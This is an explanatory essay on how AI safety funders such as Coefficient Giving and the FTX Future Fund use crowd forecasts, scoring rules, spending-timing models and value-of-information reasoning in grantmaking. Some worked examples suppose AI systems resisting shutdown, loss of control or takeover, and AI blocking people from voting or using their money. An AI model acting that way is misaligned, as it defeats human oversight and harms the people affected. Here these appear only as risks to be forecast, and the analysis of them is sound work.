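# How AI safety funders use crowd forecasts: grant priorities, prizes for changing a funder's mind, and paying for the platforms

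## Who the funders are and what kinds of forecast they use

Philanthropic funders of AI safety pay for research, training and policy work that aims to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing a catastrophe. Much of their concern is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, and the chance that people lose control of it. This has never happened, and nobody knows when AGI will come, but funders still have to decide how much to spend on the danger and how soon.

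A funder of malaria programmes can look up how many people malaria killed last year and what earlier programmes did about it, but an AI safety funder has no past catastrophes to count. Coefficient Giving, a large American grantmaker, funds global health and AI safety on a similar scale. For 2026 it committed $1 billion to programmes that the charity evaluator GiveWell recommends on the kind of evidence available for malaria (Reid 2026, *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*), and it expects to commit more than $1 billion to AI safety in the same year (*We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*). When the goal is to lower the probability of a global catastrophe, Coefficient Giving (2025) finds formal cost-effectiveness analysis of single grants "less illuminating", and its staff rely more on intermediate goals and on ranking proposals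 against one another.

Somebody therefore has to estimate the probabilities by judgement. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* for AI forecasting tools makes this case for judgmental forecasting in general: statistical models need data, and there are none for extreme events that have never occurred, such as nuclear war. The forecast behind a grant can be one employee's opinion or the median of a large crowd's estimates, and these deserve different amounts of trust.

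### The funders

The FTX Future Fund lasted less than a year. It launched in late February 2022 with money mainly from Sam Bankman-Fried, head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and large contributions from three of his associates, as Blockworks reported in *FTX Launches Philanthropic Fund With Plans To Deploy at Least $100M*. According to Fortune (2022), the fund planned to give at least $100 million and possibly $1 billion in its first year, and had awarded $160 million by September 1. In *Future Fund June 2022 Update*, Beckstead, Leopold and colleagues (2022) counted 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, of which 76, worth $20 million, were for AI. That November, FTX filed for bankruptcy and the fund's staff resigned. The fund matters here mostly because its staff published their probabilities and offered prizes for arguments that would change those probabilities.

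Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is much larger and still active. It grew out of a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, who remain its main donors. When it was renamed, it had helped them give away more than $4 billion across all causes. It began funding AI safety in 2015. It committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024, $351 million in 2025, and $352 million in August 2026 alone. One recent grant, $160 million for a new alignment research organisation called Resolution, matches the total the Future Fund had awarded by September 2022. The head of this grantmaking says one reason for the hurry is that many experts now expect transformative AI sooner, as does the head personally. Coefficient Giving attaches no probability to either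 statement.

The other funders are smaller, though some are growing quickly. In the table below, the figures for Coefficient Giving are its own. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 figure comes from its *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025), and the remaining figures come from the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest for people seeking or giving money in the field.

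| Funder | What it is | AI safety giving, 2025 | Expected, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Grantmaker for Good Ventures and other donors | $351M | over $1B |
| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to major donors | $60M | $350M |
| OpenAI Foundation | Nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI | none | $250M |
| Macroscopic | Swiss nonprofit that also invests for profit | $30M | $100M |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Grant rounds with Jaan Tallinn's money | $35M | $20–40M |
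| Schmidt Sciences | Science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt | $10M | $20M |

Many of these figures are best guesses. For example, the 2026 figure for Longview is double the increase in its website total over the first half of the year. The *Bulletin* puts Coefficient Giving at $400 million for 2025 because it counts a different set of grants.

Some of this money depends on how well the AI industry does. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz are both heavily exposed to AI, and asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. Such a loss would probably shrink safety budgets just as AGI came to look further off. A commenter on Chen's draft reported getting an estimate of 10% from the AI model Claude, and said their own guess would have been higher.

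### Five kinds of number

The simplest kind is a **staff member's credence**, one person's own probability for a claim. Beckstead, Leopold and colleagues (2022), in *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize*, gave three: 20% for AGI by 2043, 60% for AGI by 2100, and 15% for an existential catastrophe through loss of control if AGI arrives by 2070. (An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential.) In a footnote, they attribute all three to Nick Beckstead, who ran the fund, and warn that the rest of the team and the donors may not share them. Beckstead reached the AGI probabilities by blending several rough models in his head. He did not aggregate other people's forecasts, and no one was paid for accuracy. Staff credences can be tested on smaller matters. Grantmakers at Coefficient Giving often write down probabilities for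 how their grants will turn out, and can check them a few years later.

A **crowd forecast** is a single probability or date computed from many people's answers. It usually comes from a forecasting platform, a website that collects and scores forecasts without any trading. On Metaculus, the best known in this field, thousands of volunteers enter probabilities, and the site publishes a median that gives recent entries more weight. If five people answer 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, their median is 10% and their mean is about 25%, so one very high forecast can more than double the mean while changing the median much less. Accurate forecasters earn rankings and, in tournaments, cash. Metaculus adds up how far each person's scores beat everyone else's and divides the prize pool in proportion to the square of that total. Its staff resolve each question according to its written terms. Combining forecasts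 helps only if people's errors differ. Metaculus says the wisdom of the crowd works "provided the whole group is not biased in the same way", and people who choose to forecast AI on a website may well share some biases.

In a **prediction market**, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as the probability. Traders who think the price is too low buy, which pushes it up. Those who stake more have more influence on the price, and those who are right make a profit. Manifold, a company in which the Future Fund invested, runs such a market with play money. In a real-money market that pays no interest on stakes, the price of a contract on a distant event can be lower than the event's probability. A platform's median doesn't have this problem. Suppose a contract pays $1 in sixteen years. At 4% interest, that dollar is worth about 53 cents today, so a trader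 who thinks the event has a 40% chance of happening should pay no more than about 21 cents. A reader who treats that price as a probability would think the chance is 21%.

Funders can also **commission a panel of superforecasters**, generalists with excellent records on short-range questions. The funder chooses the questions, and a company such as Good Judgment chooses the forecasters. Organisers usually report the panel's median or average. Members are typically paid a fee for taking part, and any reward for accuracy comes only after the questions resolve. The Future Fund wanted such a panel to check whether it was judging prize entries fairly. Beckstead and colleagues noted that superforecasters had shown superior records only on shorter-term events, and said the fund thought of them as "a lay jury of smart, calibrated, impartial people". That description is a reason to value their impartiality,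 but it gives little reason to expect accurate forecasts about AGI in 2070.

An **expert survey** collects forecasts from people chosen for their knowledge of a field, regardless of their forecasting record. The Future Fund set aside up to $250,000 for the research group AI Impacts to rerun a 2016 survey of AI experts, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*. Respondents normally answer once and are not paid for accuracy, and researchers combine their answers into a median or an average curve. Some of the answers can eventually be checked, but usually nobody scores each respondent, so experts who do well one year get no extra weight the next.

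AI models are also starting to supply forecasts, like the 10% in Chen's discussion. Another commenter there wrote that AIs are "now superhuman at forecasting" and could simply estimate the odds of a crash. However skilled they are in general, their forecasts about extinction face the same scoring problem as everyone else's.

### What a credence means, and what it supposes

Beckstead and colleagues described their numbers as fair betting odds, not as the output of a tested model. On this reading, a credence of 15% means that Beckstead would be about equally willing to buy or sell, for 15 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true. Two people can look at the same evidence and hold different credences without either having made an arithmetical mistake.

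The 15% is also a conditional probability: the probability of one event supposing that another happens. To get the plain probability that AGI arrives by 2070 and leads to catastrophe, one has to multiply by the chance of AGI by 2070. Beckstead did not list that chance, but did describe a curve that falls steadily from 2022 to 2100 and is about twice as high at the start as at the end. With 60% of the probability lying before 2100, such a curve gives about 20% by 2043, which agrees with the published figure, and about 41% by 2070. Then:

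P(AGI by 2070 and catastrophe) = 0.15 × 0.41 ≈ 0.06

So reading the 15% as Beckstead's overall probability of catastrophe from AGI by 2070 more than doubles his actual estimate. The forecast also depends on the contest's definition of AGI, which covered a world where, for any job a person can do, some computer program can do it for $25 an hour or less. It also covered any AI that transformed the world to a comparable degree. Someone with a stricter definition could agree with Beckstead about everything that will happen and still report a lower chance of AGI.

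### Scoring, and the question nobody can score

A forecaster's record means something only if the scoring rule rewards honesty. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* illustrates the problem with a die. Suppose the rule gives each forecaster the probability they put on whatever happened. The true chance of a six is about 17%. Someone who enters 17% scores 0.72 on average, and someone who enters 5% scores 0.80, so the rule pays people to exaggerate. A proper scoring rule is one under which forecasters do best on average by entering what they believe. Metaculus builds its scores on the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. If a forecaster believes p and enters q, the average score is

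p × ln(q) + (1 − p) × ln(1 − q),

and this is largest when q equals p. The rule works because confident mistakes are very expensive. Moving from 99% to 99.9% gains almost nothing if the forecaster is right, and costs a great deal if not.

Now let the question be whether humanity will go extinct by 2100, and take a forecaster who believes that the chance is 10%. Metaculus accepts nothing below 0.1%, so compare an honest 10% with that floor. On the site's Baseline score, where 50% earns zero and a perfect forecast earns 100, the results are these:

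| Entry | Score if humanity survives | Score if it goes extinct | Average if both scores count | Average if only survivors keep score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +85 | −232 | +53 | +76 |
| 0.1% | +99.9 | −897 | 0 | +90 |

If both scores counted, a forecaster would do much better by answering honestly. But after extinction, nobody would be left to award the −897 or receive it. With only the survival score left, the lowest permitted number is the best entry whatever the forecaster believes. A forecaster who said 90% and turned out to be right would receive no score. Markets don't solve this problem, because a contract that pays only on extinction would have no living holder to pay, and a purely self-interested trader would sell it at almost any price. Many forecasters probably still answer extinction questions sincerely, out of interest or public spirit. But the incentive that makes other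 crowd forecasts credible is absent here, and no record of past successes on such questions can exist. The betting definition of a credence has the same problem, because nobody could collect the winnings from a bet on extinction.

The Future Fund's 15% would be even harder to score. Metaculus annuls a conditional question when its condition fails, so nobody would get a score if AGI had not arrived by 2070. If AGI arrived and people died out, nobody would be left to score the forecast. If AGI arrived and people survived, the question would stay open, because the proposition sets a deadline for AGI but none for the catastrophe. People who survived a lasting loss of control might be able to judge the forecast, but they could easily disagree over whether humanity's potential was gone for good.

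Forecasts of when AGI will arrive are easier to check. In 2043, people will be able to say whether the event Beckstead gave a 20% chance has happened, though they may disagree about what counts as a comparable transformation. Because direct feedback on global catastrophic risks is "rare or delayed", the *Request for Proposals* suggests breaking the large question of catastrophe into smaller ones about precursors and necessary conditions. Coefficient Giving wanted AI tools to help with that work, though it has since closed the Forecasting Fund behind the request. Forecasters can build a track record on the smaller questions, but how far their skill carries over to the large one is a matter of judgement, because nobody can check the large one.

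## How a probability can change what a funder pays for

A probability of catastrophe can affect how much a funder gives to AI safety, how fast it spends the money and which projects it picks, even if nobody can score that probability. A new forecast matters only if it would change one of these decisions.

### Choosing between causes

The expected value of a grant against a catastrophe is

value = p × r × S,

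where p is the probability of the catastrophe without the grant, r is the share of that probability the grant removes, and S is what the catastrophe would destroy.

Suppose a $100 million programme would remove one ten-thousandth of the risk from AI, and count only the eight billion people alive today as the stakes. With Beckstead's 15% and a 41% chance of AGI by 2070, the programme saves about 49,000 lives in expectation, for roughly $2,000 each. Suppose also that the funder could save a life for $5,000 through a health charity, and that a weaker AI programme at the same price would remove three-tenths as much risk. The cost per life depends on the probability like this:

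| Probability of catastrophe if AGI arrives by 2070 | Stronger programme | Weaker programme |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | $870 | $2,900 |
| 15% | $2,000 | $6,800 |
| 7% | $4,400 | $14,500 |
| 1% | $30,500 | $102,000 |

At 15%, the funder pays for the stronger programme but not the weaker one. At 7% it makes the same choices, although it now thinks the danger is less than half as large. At 35% it pays for both programmes, and at 1% it pays for neither. The stronger programme beats the health charity when the figure in the left column is above about 6% (2.5% after multiplying by the chance of AGI), and the weaker one needs about 20%. This is one reason for a funder to reserve prizes for arguments that change its probability by a large amount.

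With hundreds of proposals, some will be close to the funding bar, so a smaller change in p will still redirect some money. The amount depends on how quickly returns diminish. In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer (2022) guess that doubling a year's research spending adds only 23% to that year's progress. If a funder split its budget between AI safety and one other cause, and both had returns like that, a fall in p from 15% to 7% would cut the best ratio of AI safety money to other money by about two-thirds.

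The stakes matter as much as the probability. A funder that counts future generations might make S a hundred times larger, and then the stronger programme beats the health charity at any probability above 0.06%. The dispute between 1% and 35% then doesn't affect that funder's choice between AI safety and malaria. It still affects the choice between AI and another threat to humanity's future, such as an engineered pandemic, because S is the same enormous number for both.

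### Spending now or later

Assume for the moment that money still unspent when AGI arrives is worthless to a safety funder. If h is the chance of AGI in the coming year and g is the return on investments, a dollar kept for a year is worth on average

(1 − h) × (1 + g)

of today's dollars. Waiting pays if this is more than 1, which is roughly when the return is higher than the yearly chance of AGI. Take a return of 7%. At a 2% yearly chance of AGI, a dollar held for ten years is worth $1.61 on average, and the funder should wait. At 10% a year it is worth only 69 cents, and the funder should spend. The two options are equal at about 6.5%.

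In 2022, Beckstead's 20% chance of AGI by 2043 was equivalent to about 1% a year. Metaculus forecasters expected it sooner, though their question used its own definition of AGI. Cook and Corlouer recorded the community's forecast that October as a 25% chance by 2030 and 50% by 2040, or about 4% a year. The Metaculus rate was nearly four times Beckstead's, but both were below 6.5%, so a funder following this rule would have waited under either forecast.

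The rule is too crude to follow because it assumes a dollar buys the same amount of safety whenever the funder spends it. If doubling one year's spending adds only 23% to that year's research, a funder does better to spread the money over many years, including early ones. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* describes an early model that leaves out these diminishing returns. Its funder chooses once a decade how much to spend, can turn money into research instantly, and values whatever money is left after a friendly AGI arrives. With a median arrival date of 2050, the best spending rate peaks at 3% of capital a year. With a median ten years away it is 5%, and with a median a century away the funder spends nothing for fifty years.

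Cook and Corlouer built a more detailed model, in which a single funder controls all the money for AI safety and wants the highest possible chance that AGI goes well. A stripped-down version has three equations:

M′ = gM − x

R′ = x^η

U = ∫ f(t) ÷ (1 + e^(−l(R(t) − R₀))) dt

Money M grows at rate g and shrinks by yearly spending x. Spending adds to a stock of research R, with diminishing returns because η is 0.3. The last line gives the overall chance of success, U. For every date t, it multiplies the probability f(t) that AGI arrives then by the chance that it goes well given the research done so far. That chance follows an S-shaped curve, so extra research does little at first, a lot around the halfway point R₀, and little again once success is nearly certain. The steepness of the middle depends on l. The full model also lets the funder buy influence over AI developers, which loses half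 its value in about 2.8 years and gets more expensive as competitors arrive. A computer searches for the spending path with the highest U.

The table below shows the best average annual spending for 2022–2030, as a share of capital. The rows differ mainly in the chance of success if AGI had arrived immediately, which is 25%, 10% or 4%.

| Difficulty of making AGI safe | Median AGI date 2030 | 2040 | 2050 |
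|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5–6.5% |

Cook and Corlouer estimated actual spending at no more than 3% a year, so they concluded that funders were spending too slowly in every case. The hard row changes most because of the S-shaped curve. If the problem is hard and AGI is decades away, early spending achieves little, and it is better to save until there is enough money to reach the steep part of the curve, but if AGI is due in 2030, there is no time to save.

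A platform forecast plays only a small part in this. Users of the model enter two dates, and Cook and Corlouer mention the Metaculus forecast at that step as a reference. Their middle column has the same median as Metaculus, 2040, but reaches 75% in 2060 rather than 2072. The other inputs, around 40 in all, are mostly Cook's guesses, and Cook gave each guess "at least five minutes" of thought and "sometimes no more". One guess put the wealth available to the wider movement at $32.3 billion, of which $17 billion was Bankman-Fried's. It was badly out of date within weeks, when FTX filed for bankruptcy. When Cook later let nearly all the inputs vary at random, the best constant rate was 4–6% a year. That still favours spending faster than 3%, but it gives little support to 35%. The model also leaves out safety research funded by others, which its creators consider its biggest weakness.

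In a follow-up, *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, Cook (2022) asked how much a better forecast would help a funder. The two direct inputs are the Metaculus community's forecast, which by then had a median of 2039, and another forecast with a median of 2027. A funder starts nearly certain of one forecast, becomes nearly certain of the other and changes its spending to match. Cook compares the chance of success under the new and old spending schedules, judging both by the funder's new beliefs. In relative terms, the new schedule raises the chance of success by 35–40% when the funder moves from the Metaculus dates to the early ones, and by about 20% when it moves the other way. But if the funder's confidence in the early dates changes by less than ten percentage points, there is little or no gain, and even a move from 40% to 60% achieves very little.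 Cook also thought that funders were spending too slowly under either forecast, which would mean they should have sped up without waiting to learn which was right.

All of this assumes that safety money is useless, or nearly so, once AGI arrives. The philosopher Will MacAskill and the researcher Tom Davidson reject that assumption in Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, a podcast from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. They think investments could plausibly grow 10 to 100 times, and argue for spending most philanthropic money during the intelligence explosion, a period in which AI rapidly improves AI. To see what this does to the simple rule, let v be the value of a dollar that is still unspent when AGI arrives, compared with a dollar spent today. Keeping a dollar for a year is then worth

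(1 − h) × (1 + g) + h × v.

A funder can spend a dollar now or save it for a year at a 7% return. The choice depends on v, the value of the saved dollar if AGI arrives that year, relative to a dollar spent now. If the chance of AGI that year is 10%, saving is better when v is above 0.37. A higher chance of AGI favors saving if v is above 1.07 and spending if v is below it, so two funders who accept the same forecast could respond to it in opposite ways because they disagree about v.

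MacAskill suggested in a draft that a large donor might give away 5% of its current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* recommends 30–50%, mainly because future donors already hold AI shares too. A billion dollars might be half of all giving in the field this year, but if it grows tenfold while everyone else's money does the same, it could be $10 billion out of a trillion. A better forecast of when AGI will arrive wouldn't settle the disagreement, which is about what money will buy later.

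The probabilities of different arrival dates can also affect which date a funder prepares for. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) recommends weighing each date by its probability and by how much good the funder could do in that case. For work against AI takeover, that good is the risk the funder could remove, multiplied by how good the future would be without a takeover. Two researchers estimated that this future would be worth more if AI research became fully automated by 2035 instead of 2027: 29% more according to Mia, and 54% more according to Will. If the two dates are equally likely, preparing for 2027 is better only if the funder can remove over 29% more risk in that case (on Mia's figure) or over 54% more (on Will's). If 2027 is twice as likely, preparing for it is better even if the funder can remove only about two-thirds as much risk (Mia) or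 three-quarters as much (Will). The two researchers suspect that large sums are hard to spend well by 2027, so they suggest that funders concentrate on dates nearer 2035. They admit that their estimates could have come out the other way on a different day.

### Finding out more before choosing

A funder can also pay to learn something before it picks a project. The value of information is how much better its decision is likely to be with the answer:

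value of information = expected value of choosing after the answer − expected value of choosing now.

A funder might have to choose between a project worth 30 units if AI systems start resisting shutdown by 2030 and 2 units if they don't, and a safe alternative worth 10 units either way. At a 20% chance of resistance, the project is worth 7.6 units on average, so the funder chooses the alternative. If the funder could learn beforehand whether resistance will occur, it would choose the project when it will and the alternative when it won't, for an average of 14 units. Learning this is therefore worth 4 units, the difference between 14 and 10.

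A forecast is worth less than knowing the answer, and sometimes it is worth nothing. The project becomes a better choice than the safe one when the probability reaches about 29%. If a panel of forecasters has a one-in-three chance of reporting 40% and will otherwise report 10%, hiring it is worth about 1.1 units. If the panel will report either 15% or 25%, hiring it is worth nothing, because the funder will choose the safe project however accurate the panel is.

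So it matters a great deal which questions forecasters answer. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes how the Forecasting Research Institute, with funding from Open Philanthropy, tried to find more useful questions about AI risk. Researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI or existential risk and three superforecasters for about an hour each. They asked each person how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100, and then which events, each with at least a 10% chance of happening, would change that probability a lot. Staff turned the answers into 75 questions precise enough to resolve.

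Eight forecasters then judged the questions. Seven were official superforecasters, and the eighth had a comparable record. They spent about a minute on each of the 75 questions, and later about twenty minutes on each of a smaller set. For every question, they estimated how likely the event was and how likely extinction would be if it happened. The full ratings covered 13 of the generated questions and 10 popular ones from Metaculus and Manifold.

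McCaslin and colleagues also call their measure "value of information", but it measures changes in belief and involves no decision. It is

P(yes) × D(yes) + P(no) × D(no),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far a new probability is from the old one. They divide this by the highest value possible, so a question's score is the share of a forecaster's uncertainty about extinction that the answer would remove on average. Say a forecaster puts extinction at 1%, and thinks an event with a 10% chance would raise that to 5%. If the event doesn't happen, the probability falls to about 0.6%. This question scores about 9%.

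Among questions that resolve by 2030, the generated ones were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = .025, so chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in forty). For questions that resolve between 2050 and 2070, the ratio was eleven, but this result could more easily be chance (p = .10). Nine of the 13 generated questions scored higher than all ten popular questions from the platforms. Popular questions about chess and AI-made films scored 0.00%.

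Both scores behind the ratio are small. On average, in the published ratings for 2030, the answer to a generated question would remove about 1.2% of a forecaster's uncertainty, and the answer to a popular platform question about 0.1%. With only eight forecasters, one unusual opinion can also change an average a lot. The top question for 2030 was whether AI systems would stop large numbers of people from voting, travelling or using their money. It averaged 3.55%, but one forecaster's score was 25%, and the other seven averaged only about 0.5%. The comparison also favoured the generated questions, because most of them had passed a screening round for informativeness, while the researchers chose the platform questions mainly for popularity. McCaslin and colleagues note that platforms don't try to maximise this measure, and warn against treating the result as decisive.

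These eight superforecasters were also not much like the funders who might use the questions. On average, they put the probability of AI-caused extinction by 2100 at 0.25%, while a separate group of 11 concerned experts averaged 17% and found different questions informative. The experts ranked a popular Metaculus question about whether machines would match human intelligence by 2040 third out of 13, while the superforecasters ranked it twelfth. Only four experts rated it, so this is weak evidence. But a funder who is already worried about AI may have more to learn from the popular questions than the nine-to-one ratio suggests.

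An informative answer may also come too late. In a later survey, the superforecasters' average probability of extinction was 0.94%, after two of them had raised their estimates. It would rise to about 6.2% if experts judged by 2030 that extinction-level pathogens would soon be feasible at low cost, and if by 2050 AI had unintentionally killed more than a million people without an effective response. A funder who shared these beliefs would turn down the stronger $100 million programme now, since it is worth funding only if the probability is at least 2.5%, and would pay for it after those events. But the forecasters gave only a 2.8% chance that both would happen, and the second might not be settled until 2050, when most of today's grant money will be gone.

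### When the probability cancels out

A sceptic could accept all this arithmetic and still doubt that probabilities decide many grants. Grantmakers also ask how much a project can achieve (its tractability) and how little others already spend on the problem (its neglectedness). In the formula, both affect r, and r is usually far less certain than p. Moving from 7% to 35% multiplies p by five, but two informed people could easily disagree by a factor of a hundred about how much risk a research project will remove. For two AI safety grants aimed at the same catastrophe, p and S are also the same, so

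value of A ÷ value of B = (r of A) ÷ (r of B).

Because the probability cancels out, a funder with a fixed AI safety budget will rank such projects in the same order whether it puts the probability at 1% or 35%. Much everyday grantmaking probably works this way, including Coefficient Giving's ranking of proposals.

A shortage of good projects can also stop a forecast from changing what a funder spends. EA Funds, which makes grants on behalf of smaller donors, argued in 2026 that AI safety lacks organisations able to use the money that is coming, citing an estimate that new AI wealth could add $37–100 billion a year to philanthropy. A commenter on *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* guessed that Open Philanthropy set its savings rate by whether it could find good projects, not by when it expected AGI. The model's creator replied that the best spending rate is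 still worth knowing if the field can grow to absorb more money. That seems right, because a funder who wants to spend faster in three years can start paying for new organisations and training now.

A forecast about other donors can be a reason to give sooner, even without a forecast of AGI. *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* (2025) argues that money probably goes further now than it will in a few years, once people who got rich from the AI company Anthropic start giving. *we need unhobbled donors* also predicts that new money will change which projects are neglected, and urges donors to give before it arrives.

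The sceptic's objection is much weaker for decisions about how fast to spend. In Cook and Corlouer's results, moving the median AGI date from 2050 to 2030 multiplies the best spending rate by about 1.7 if safety is easy and by at least five if it is hard. Going from easy to hard changes the rate by a factor of at most about three. These factors depend on the ranges they chose, but in their model the date matters at least as much as the difficulty.

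The date can also change the ranking of projects within AI safety, because r may depend on it. Forethought's example is outreach to school and university students, which is worth much less if AI research is fully automated by 2027, while detailed plans using existing safety techniques are worth most in that case. Suppose outreach removes 10 units of risk if AGI comes late and 1 if it comes early, while the plans remove 3 if it comes late and 6 if it comes early. At a 30% chance of early arrival, outreach is worth 7.3 and the plans 3.9. At 70%, outreach is worth 3.7 and the plans 5.1, so a funder whose forecast moved from 30% to 70% should switch from outreach to the plans.

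## Decisions in which funders say crowd forecasts played a part

When a funder cites a forecast, the forecast may have changed its decision, or the funder may have decided first and cited the forecast afterwards. A citation alone shows only that the funder knew about the forecast. A statement that the forecast influenced the decision is better evidence, especially if it comes from the funder. The best evidence would be a record of what the funder planned before seeing the forecast and what it did afterwards. For crowd forecasts and AI safety grants, the public record contains citations and a few general statements of influence, but no clear before-and-after account.

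### The request for AI benchmarks

The best-documented case is a $25 million programme to measure what AI systems can do. In November 2023, Open Philanthropy asked researchers to propose new benchmarks, or standard tests, for AI agents. These are language models connected to tools, such as a web browser, so that they can carry out long tasks on their own. Open Philanthropy expected to pay $0.3–3 million per project and closed the request in July 2024.

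The Forecasting Research Institute traces the request partly to its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which experts and superforecasters forecast risks to humanity and tried to persuade one another. In a reply to Abramovitch's *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* (2026), the institute's chief executive wrote that the tournament's forecasts implied most existing benchmarks would saturate within a few years, with top scores too close to perfect to distinguish between models. Progress on those benchmarks also did not explain why people disagreed about AI's impact. The chief executive says the institute heard that these findings had played a role in the request, but doesn't say from whom.

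Open Philanthropy's own text supports the point about disagreement, citing the XPT as an example of how rarely debate produces agreement. It also notes that participants broadly agreed about how fast benchmark scores would rise. A footnote adds that sceptical and concerned experts had made the same forecasts for two popular tests, MATH and MMLU. The main text doesn't cite the XPT as evidence of benchmark saturation. It criticises existing tests for consisting mostly of self-contained questions, games or simple web tasks. It does mention that scores on several benchmarks had recently jumped from under 10% to over 50%, but as an observed result rather than a forecast.

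The shared forecasts were a good reason to want a different kind of test. Suppose a worried expert and a sceptic both give AI an 80% chance of passing a maths exam. A pass would give nobody a reason to trust one of them over the other. Now suppose the task is harder, such as earning a million dollars online, and the worried expert says 60% while the sceptic says 10%. A pass multiplies the odds that the worried expert has the better picture of AI by 0.6 ÷ 0.1 = 6, and a failure divides those odds by 0.9 ÷ 0.4 = 2.25. Open Philanthropy wanted benchmarks like this, on which a high score would shift sceptics' views and a low score would reassure worried people. It also cited early evidence that harder, more realistic tests could change minds. That evidence came from a follow-up to the XPT, which the institute later published as *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*.

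Open Philanthropy did not want more forecasts from this programme, and its rules excluded projects like the XPT. It did fund some forecasts through a smaller companion request for proposals, which closed in May 2024 after $2 million in grants. Coefficient Giving lists an expert panel to forecast AI's capabilities and economic effects among those grants.

The funder also cited surprisingly rapid progress in language models and researchers' criticisms of existing tests as reasons for the benchmarks, and it based much of its view of what agents might soon do on informal conversations with AI researchers. It worried that better tests could speed up dangerous AI. Ajeya Cotra, who led the request, asked 47 senior people in the field whether the request would do more good than harm, partly to learn whether most of them would want to stop it. Of the 30 who answered, 25 were positive or leaned that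 way, and one leaned against. That poll may have been a more direct check on the decision than the XPT, though Cotra chose whom to ask.

The claim that this forecast influenced the decision fits the dates, because the XPT report came out four months before the request. Ezra Karger, the report's first author, also commented on a draft. But there is no public evidence that Open Philanthropy would have skipped the programme, or funded different tests, without the tournament. The XPT also recruited its own forecasters, so this case is weak evidence of the influence of an open platform such as Metaculus.

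By 2025, Coefficient Giving, then still called Open Philanthropy, could argue for harder tests without forecasts that AI would saturate existing ones. In a follow-up request, it pointed to GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions on which the best AI score had risen from 56% to 87.7%, while human experts scored 69.7%. To show disagreement about the future, it cited a 2023 survey of machine-learning researchers. Their median date for AI to be able to automate all tasks was 2048, compared with 2120 for all occupations.

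### Research commissioned to inform grants

The Forecasting Research Institute's chief executive also says that the institute has completed commissioned research to inform Coefficient Giving's grantmaking directly, but does not name a grant, question or result in the reply. Commissioning a forecast shows that a funder thought the answer might help, but the funder may still have made the same grants it would have made without the forecast.

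Open Philanthropy's staff have described their use of forecasts in similarly general terms. Tereick (2024), in *New Open Philanthropy Grantmaking Program*, announced that forecasting had become an official focus area, with a team of two. The team also managed forecasting services for colleagues, work that Tereick expected to be "less public". In reply to sceptical comments, Tereick confirmed that past forecasting grants were made partly to inform the funder's own decisions.

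Tereick called the XPT a success, saying it had certainly changed the beliefs of some people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its money and time, and so had influenced where money went and which careers people chose. Tereick was speaking as an insider at the funder, but gave no names or sums. Another commenter pointed out that superforecasters worry much less about existential risk than most people in the movement do, and thought it very unlikely that this had changed any spending.

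A commenter on Abramovitch's essay makes a more specific claim, that research by Open Philanthropy and others on how hard it is to grow meat from cells has plausibly led to a better use of millions of dollars, because donors had good alternatives for helping farm animals, such as campaigns against cages. A second commenter wasn't sure that the research had moved opinion in the right direction. Still, a forecast that cultured meat is unlikely to succeed could redirect money, because it weakens the case for funding cultured meat without weakening the case for cage campaigns. A lower probability of AI catastrophe does much less to help a funder choose between two AI safety projects.

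### Forecasts of how grants will turn out

Open Philanthropy's grantmakers have made thousands of forecasts about their own grants. These are individual forecasts, not crowd forecasts, but they are tied much more closely to particular decisions than any platform's forecasts are. Staff who recommend a grant write up the case for it on a form with an optional section for predictions. One prediction was a 70% chance that a grantee would have staff in at least two European countries besides the UK by January 2018. Staff later mark their own predictions true or false, usually when the grant comes up for renewal.

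Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, published the results. By March 2022, staff had made 2,850 predictions and scored 743 of them as true or false. Prieto measured their accuracy with the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (p − outcome)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The staff scored 0.217. A forecaster who gave only probabilities of 68% or 32%, and whose forecasts came true at those rates, would score about the same.

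Prieto's figures also show where the staff were weak. The Brier score splits into parts, roughly like this:

0.217 ≈ 0.250 − 0.037 + 0.004

About half the predictions came true, so giving every event that same chance would score 0.250. The 0.037 is the staff's resolution, which measures how well their forecasts separated the events that happened from the ones that didn't, and could have been as high as 0.25. The remaining 0.004 is calibration error, the penalty when, for example, events given a 70% chance don't happen 70% of the time. So staff were good at judging how unsure they should be, but not very good at telling which predictions would come true.

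Staff did worst when they felt nearly certain. Events they gave more than a 90% chance happened only slightly more than half the time, though that group contained just eight scored predictions. Most forecasts took seconds or minutes to make, so more effort might improve them, but Prieto was unsure whether the extra time would be worth it. Prieto also warned that staff may have picked easy events or resolved unclear cases in their own favour, and that the scored predictions were not a random sample.

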